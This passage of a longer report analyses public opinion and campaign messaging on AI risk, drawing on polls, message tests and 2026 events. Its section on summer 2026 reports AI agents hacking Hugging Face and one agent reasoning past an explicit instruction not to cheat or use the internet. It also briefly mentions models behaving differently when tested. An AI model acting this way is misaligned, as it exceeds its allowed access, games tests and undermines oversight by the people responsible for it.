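These experiments mostly measured opinions, though Johanna also asked people whether they intended to read more or talk to others about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand regulation, tried to find messages that would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages, and so saw each message about three times.

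Messages about jobs ranked first of six, and those about children second. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should begin with harms people already recognise.

This method ranks messages well but can't show how strong any of them is, so a message that comes last may still persuade people. It also relies on people to predict what would make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues had reason to be cautious about such predictions, because people in their own focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

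A British trial supports that doubt. Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies social movements, had set out plans to test messages in Britain and the United States in a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Its trial of March 2026 measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. A tech founder gives the scores in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026):

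| Harm from AI | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The extinction argument did worst in both studies. The jobs argument did best in America but came well behind the environmental one in Britain. The founder's explanation is that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight, such as a planned data centre.

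The founder also compares a London march in February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data centre in Pennsylvania, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is poor, partly because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. The essay also treats the march as a protest about extinction, but according to PauseAI UK, which helped organise it, half of the marchers represented Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. If the low turnout counts against talk of extinction, it also counts against talk of present harms.

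### Whether this would win the wrong measures

People who organise against an immediate harm may stop once somebody fixes it. A town that objects to a data centre's water use may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere, even though the AI that runs there will be just as capable. Parents may be content with an age limit on chatbots. MIRI had given much the same reason for not campaigning on milder problems.

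Such alliances could also break if a complete halt to AI development caused a recession, because people who had joined the campaign to protect their jobs would then have a strong reason to leave it.

Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign could stop at parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving anyone the ability to test a powerful model. They hope that anger about one harm can lead to broader rules. After a teenager's suicide, for example, politicians might require companies to test their models before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers. The same rules would also be useful against a model that was hard to control.

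The tech founder offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The death of a schoolgirl, Molly Russell, drew attention to what Instagram's software was showing children, and Parliament eventually passed a broad law that ministers keep extending. This shows that a scandal about one specific problem can lead to broad powers. But those powers still mostly concern what people see and do online, and controlling the development of superhuman AI would be a much bigger step.

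The Engagious focus groups suggest that campaigners may not need to convince people about extinction to win support for some measures. Participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but more willing to accept the specific proposals.

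A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up a great deal, and it makes little sense to someone who doesn't believe in the danger. In Johanna's experiment, support for even a six-month pause rose most among people who read the frightening article.

Talking about near harms may also be the only way to reach some people. One person who replied to the founder's essay thought extinction risk was massively overblown and would never join a movement devoted to it, but would join one about harms plainly visible now.

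### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction draw attention away from problems such as biased software and misinformation. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none.

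The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows most of their effects on opinions about present harms. The adjusted *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the number of questions tested.

| Experiment | Question about present harms | Change | Adjusted *p* |
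|---|---|---|---|
| First | Can AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Second | How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | How serious would they be? (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Can AI cause them? (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | How likely are they? (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Third | How serious would they be? (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, the changes would be negative. Only one change is negative, and it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It might have been a real effect, but it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Participants in every group also thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

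A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, takes this as proof that the complaint about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Her caution is sensible, because the experiments tested what individuals think just after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't settle whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Some critics believe it has, by feeding hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment then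 made more people worry about extinction.

A newspaper reader can worry about extinction without worrying less about other AI harms, but a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose, and so does a foundation with a fixed budget. To find out whether concern about extinction has drawn resources away from other harms in these institutions, someone would have to compare how they used their money, staff and committee hours before and after 2023.

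## How the public came to worry about AI, and about what

To follow opinion on AI across a country, researchers need polls that repeat a question in the same words over several years, and Our World in Data points out that these are rare. The American ones measure how uneasy people feel about AI in general, how much they worry that it will end the human race, and how it ranks among the other issues they care about. These three measures have moved quite differently since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

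### Unease came early and stayed

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. It first used the current wording less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the full series.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
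|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the change happened within eight months. Opinion doesn't seem to have been moving in that direction before then, since 37% were already more concerned than excited in November 2021, when Pew worded the question a little differently. But GPT-4, Yudkowsky's article in TIME and the statement on extinction all came out during those eight months, so the jump doesn't show whether people were reacting to the chatbot or to the warnings.

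The figure has hardly moved since, although AI has improved a great deal. This may be partly because the question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

Other polls did find a change. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share rose most sharply among adults under 30, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. YouGov found that the share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. The rise came at different times in the two polls, but in YouGov's it came a year before the break-ins of summer 2026.

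Using AI doesn't explain in any simple way why opinion soured. In the same YouGov poll, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, and 27% expected it to be bad. People who like AI are probably also more inclined to use it.

### Worry about extinction fell and then came back

YouGov also asks people how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April and repeated the question in November. MarketingProfs published the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2026) gives the last result from before the summer's incidents.

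| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Most of the later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of roughly 4 points. When two such polls differ, the margin for the difference is larger:

$$\sqrt{4^2 + 3.8^2} \approx 5.5 \text{ points}$$

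Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 36% to 45%, though it could easily explain the rise from 43% to 45%. In spring 2026, after three years of warnings and half a year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Americans were about as worried about extinction as they had been in spring 2023.

In the late-2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about extinction, compared with 36% overall. That fits Yudkowsky's hope that understanding leads to concern, but respondents rated their own knowledge, and people who already worry may read more about AI.

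YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Before this split, the two sides had felt much the same about the issue, which was unusual.

### How much the answers depend on the question

The question "How concerned are you?" is ambiguous. One person may say "very" because she thinks extinction is likely, and another because it would be terrible, even if it is unlikely. That helps explain why 45% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned, but only 27% of the voters in Jain's poll two months later thought extinction from AI was likely.

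The highest figure came at the end of September, when *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Some of the difference from April's 45% is probably a real change, because a great deal had happened since then. The rest may come from the wording, since a "potential threat" is a milder concern than the end of the human race.

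People also give inconsistent answers. YouGov asked whether respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were. That question covers AI, nuclear weapons and every other technology, so the figure should be well above the one for AI alone, but it is about the same or slightly lower. This resembles the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a story more believable.

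Android Central reported on an October 2025 poll in which most Americans thought AI would eventually destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Both could be true, because a machine less intelligent than people could still help someone start a war. But in YouGov's poll the following spring, 54% said AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so. The two polls may differ because people who have never thought about a question often agree with whichever statement they hear.

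Small differences in the choices offered also matter, so similar results from two polls in 2026 don't necessarily show that opinion stayed the same over the summer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% that February. In late September, after the break-ins and Coxon's resignation, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% for AP-NORC, the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago.

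However, Pew had offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. Excluding them raises the share who said "too quickly" from 63% to 75%. Nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion, so the comparable figure there is about 65%. Worry about the pace of AI therefore either stayed level or fell by ten points during an especially alarming period, depending on how one treats the unsure. We can't tell which by comparing polls from two different firms. In the earlier of two YouGov polls taken a few weeks apart in May 2026, 71% said AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026).

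### Hardly anyone's most important issue

In all these polls, the pollsters brought up AI. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, the use of AI came low on people's lists of important problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

In Jain's poll a year later, 6% of voters named AI among their top two issues, and most of them probably had reasons other than extinction. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely, but 25% of voters both thought so and left AI out of their top two. The remaining 2% are only about a third of the voters who ranked AI that high, though rounding could change that fraction a good deal.

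People who worry about human extinction don't necessarily put AI first among its possible causes. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race, but at least four other possible causes concerned more people. In August 2025, when YouGov (2025) asked respondents to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 55% chose nuclear war and 34% chose climate change.

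### What people are afraid of

YouGov's spring 2026 poll is the best guide to why the public worries about AI, because respondents rated many dangers on the same scale. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 63% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% |
| Manipulation of human behaviour | 53% |
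| Less face-to-face contact | 47% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% |
| Worse mental health problems | 43% |
| End of the human race | 18% |

Worry about job loss ranks lower here than in most other research. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state. Overall, 64% of people worried about it, while 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of people expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in one year.

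Most people did not get this fear from experience at work. In YouGov's poll, 74% said that nobody they knew had lost a job, hours or pay to AI, and 2% said it had happened to them. The share of workers who worry about their own jobs has stayed at about 35% since July 2023. People are mainly worried about what will happen to others, or later. One exception is Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old Minnesota truck driver, who told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

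Concern about children has a clearer origin. Trippenbach and colleagues examined online searches and found almost no interest in AI regulation until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had talked with a chatbot. Searches for AI regulation then rose along with searches about the case. Data centres gave people another reason to worry, unrelated to AI's capabilities, because they use a lot of electricity and households blamed them for higher bills.

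The specialists start from the fear that developers will build a machine with goals nobody intended and then be unable to correct it. Many of the public's fears, by contrast, would come true if AI worked exactly as its owners wanted. An employer might replace staff with software, a company might design a chatbot so pleasant that a lonely teenager stops seeing friends, or a propagandist might make a deepfake. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, drew much the same distinction from his university's poll, in which people worried much more about other people using AI to do harm than about AI threatening humans by itself.

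Even when the public and specialists use the same words, they may not mean the same thing. To a voter, deception by AI means a fake video of a politician, while a specialist is more likely to think of a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Some may have meant being able to shut down a superintelligence, and others may have wanted a person instead of a program to decide on their insurance claim. A poll could easily separate the two by describing each case.

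Part of the difference comes from what people expect AI to be able to do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic's staff, whom the company surveyed in-house. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

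Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If the public came to share the staff's forecasts, they would presumably worry more about unemployment too. We can't infer from this what they would think about extinction, and people who choose to work at an AI company are hardly typical even of specialists.

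### The statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was short enough for anyone to read, and the heads of leading AI companies had signed it, so it was close to an ideal test of whether expert authority alone can move the public.

The statement seems to have changed public opinion very little. In YouGov's polling, 46% of respondents were concerned about extinction in the month before the statement and 43% six months after it, and the share then fell further. Any effect on the public had worn off by the end of 2024. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, though searches measure curiosity better than belief. The statement may have mattered more to politicians and journalists, who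 could now quote a respectable source.

### The break-ins and the resignation

Earlier warnings were hypothetical, but in summer 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An agent that gets around its restrictions to finish a task had been the standard example in the literature since Bostrom, and newspapers could now report a real case without having to explain the theory.

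On September 8, Jacob Coxon posted his resignation from Anthropic. Forlini (2026) wrote in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had over 150 million views within two days. Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed with it and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The country singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers to take Coxon seriously. A friend who covers arts for local news messaged Forlini, who reports on AI for Fortune, to ask what to do about the coming apocalypse.

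Coxon's post contained little evidence in Yudkowsky's sense. Forlini complained that Coxon gave no documents, named no dangerous project and proposed no law, and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz predicted that such vague warnings would lead to "terrible policy". A listener could still reason that someone who has worked on these systems for three years, and gives up his shares to warn about them, probably believes the warning. People make this kind of inference about others all the time without training.

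Forlini offered several explanations for why this warning spread when others had not. The Hugging Face break-in had given people something concrete to imagine, and they were already anxious about data centres and jobs. If she is right, many people who shared the warning about extinction were receptive to it because they were already worried about electricity bills.

The polls that followed found large majorities worried about AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared eight days after the post, and Quinnipiac's 73% followed two weeks later. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found concern rising in Britain too. These polls came during heavy news coverage of the subject, and the rise may not last. Worry about extinction was also high in April 2023, weeks after GPT-4 came out, but it had fallen by a fifth by the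 end of 2024.

### A reader whom the arguments had not moved

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the EA Forum, describes what the break-ins added for one person. Its author had read Less Wrong for years and in 2022 found Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster intellectually convincing, but it "didn't feel that real", and the author did little about it. The author later found more moderate writers more sensible. The author also helped make a video about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and found the book increasingly silly, especially the idea that an AI would try to escape from a laboratory during a test.

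Agents then did roughly that. The author was most struck that one of them had reasoned its way past an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet. In the post, the author now describes a serious loss of control as the likely result unless society responds, but still expects society to respond and thinks the world will probably still exist in fifty years.

This fits CFAR's account of the inner simulator, which learns only from experience. The author had accepted an argument, but some other part of them kept assuming that nothing like it would happen because nothing like it ever had. A single example changed that assumption, which no essay had done.

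The change was also a reasonable response to evidence, because a step of the argument that the author had thought ridiculous came true. The incident is weaker evidence about the later steps, since an agent that breaks into a website to do better on a test is still far from one that could defeat humanity. The author admits to judging these matters largely by feel, and may have changed their view more than the incident justified.

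The author works for an AI safety organisation, so this is not how a typical voter changed their mind. Someone who had never read Yudkowsky might have seen the same story as one more computer security failure.

### The midterm elections

The November 2026 elections to Congress came two months after Coxon's post, so they offer some evidence of how voters acted on their worry. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale wrote that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI. It listed job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, but not human extinction. Candidates apparently judged that these subjects would win more votes than extinction would, even after a month of headlines about the end of the world.

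The Democrats won both houses by wide margins, but probably not because of AI. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI had decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, while groups funded by the AI industry did poorly.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Two thirds disapproved of how Donald Trump was handling AI. He had opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain. A science teacher in Utah told Ortutay and Sanders that the government was letting the companies do whatever they wanted.

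### Three accounts of what changed opinion

One account is that experience and events caused nearly all of the public's worry about AI. It fits the failure of the 2023 statement, the jump in searches after Adam Raine's death and the sharp rise in alarm in September 2026. Little of this experience was direct, though. Hardly anyone has lost a job to AI, nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people learned of these events from the news. Events also can't explain why liberals became much more worried about extinction while conservatives did not, since both heard about the same break-ins. Conservatives may have followed Trump's lead, or distrusted warnings from people who work at technology companies in California.

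Another account holds that the earlier writing mattered more. The essays and books did not persuade the public, but they meant that when something happened, there was already an explanation and there were people who could give it. Reporters could call the Hugging Face story a step towards losing control, rather than a bug, because specialists had described such a step for twenty years. Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon in public, had worked at MIRI. This account explains why the same warning had a much larger effect in 2026 than in 2023. It also explains why the person who wrote the EA Forum post needed both the argument and the incident.

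The weakness of this account is that far more people had met a similar idea in films, and in 2018 one American in eight already expected an "extremely bad" result from advanced AI. The specialists may have influenced public opinion in 2026 mostly by working inside the AI companies, because their job titles made a familiar story credible.

Asking YouGov's question in late August, after the break-ins were public but before Coxon's post, would have helped show why concern rose. If it had already risen by then, the break-ins were probably enough to raise it, but if it rose only in mid-September, the people who interpreted them mattered more.

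The remaining possibility is that the public and the specialists were never worried about the same thing. Pew's figures, the ranking of specific dangers and the issues in the midterms all support this. Someone who dislikes AI because of deepfakes and data centres can tell a pollster that it might end humanity without having accepted the specialists' argument. Trippenbach and colleagues suspected something similar in 2025, when they found that people with less money were more worried about AI and suggested that many see it as one part of a system that was already failing them.

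That account explains Americans' unease since 2023 and their behavior as voters better than it explains September 2026, when a warning about extinction rather than jobs spread further than any before it. The combination of events and prepared spokespeople better explains those weeks. Both explanations can be true because the polls were measuring different things throughout.

### Which policies both groups support

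Most Americans want more control over AI companies. In spring 2026, 75% told YouGov that AI should be more regulated, including 48% who said "much more". In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for the companies. By then, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, was calling for compulsory safeguards and testing. Most specialists want these too, and they and the public can support them for different reasons. An independent inspector can check both whether a model can escape its test environment and how it talks to a distressed teenager.

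CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. A slowdown would suit the many specialists who want more time for safety research, but it falls well short of the worldwide halt MIRI has asked for.

The public also wants policies that would do nothing about AI risk. In AP-NORC polling, about as many people called protecting workers a high priority as said the same of human control, and most also wanted the government to limit environmental damage. A rule against replacing call-centre staff would save jobs, but a company could obey it while training a far more capable model. Some specialists rank safety above jobs and would accept a good deal of unemployment if the machines were safe.

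A long halt would delay benefits that the public wants from AI. When Anthropic asked what people hoped AI would do, 48% put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain, so they see a delayed cure as a small loss by comparison. A voter who puts the chance of disaster at 1% and has a parent with Alzheimer's could fully understand their argument and still oppose a halt.
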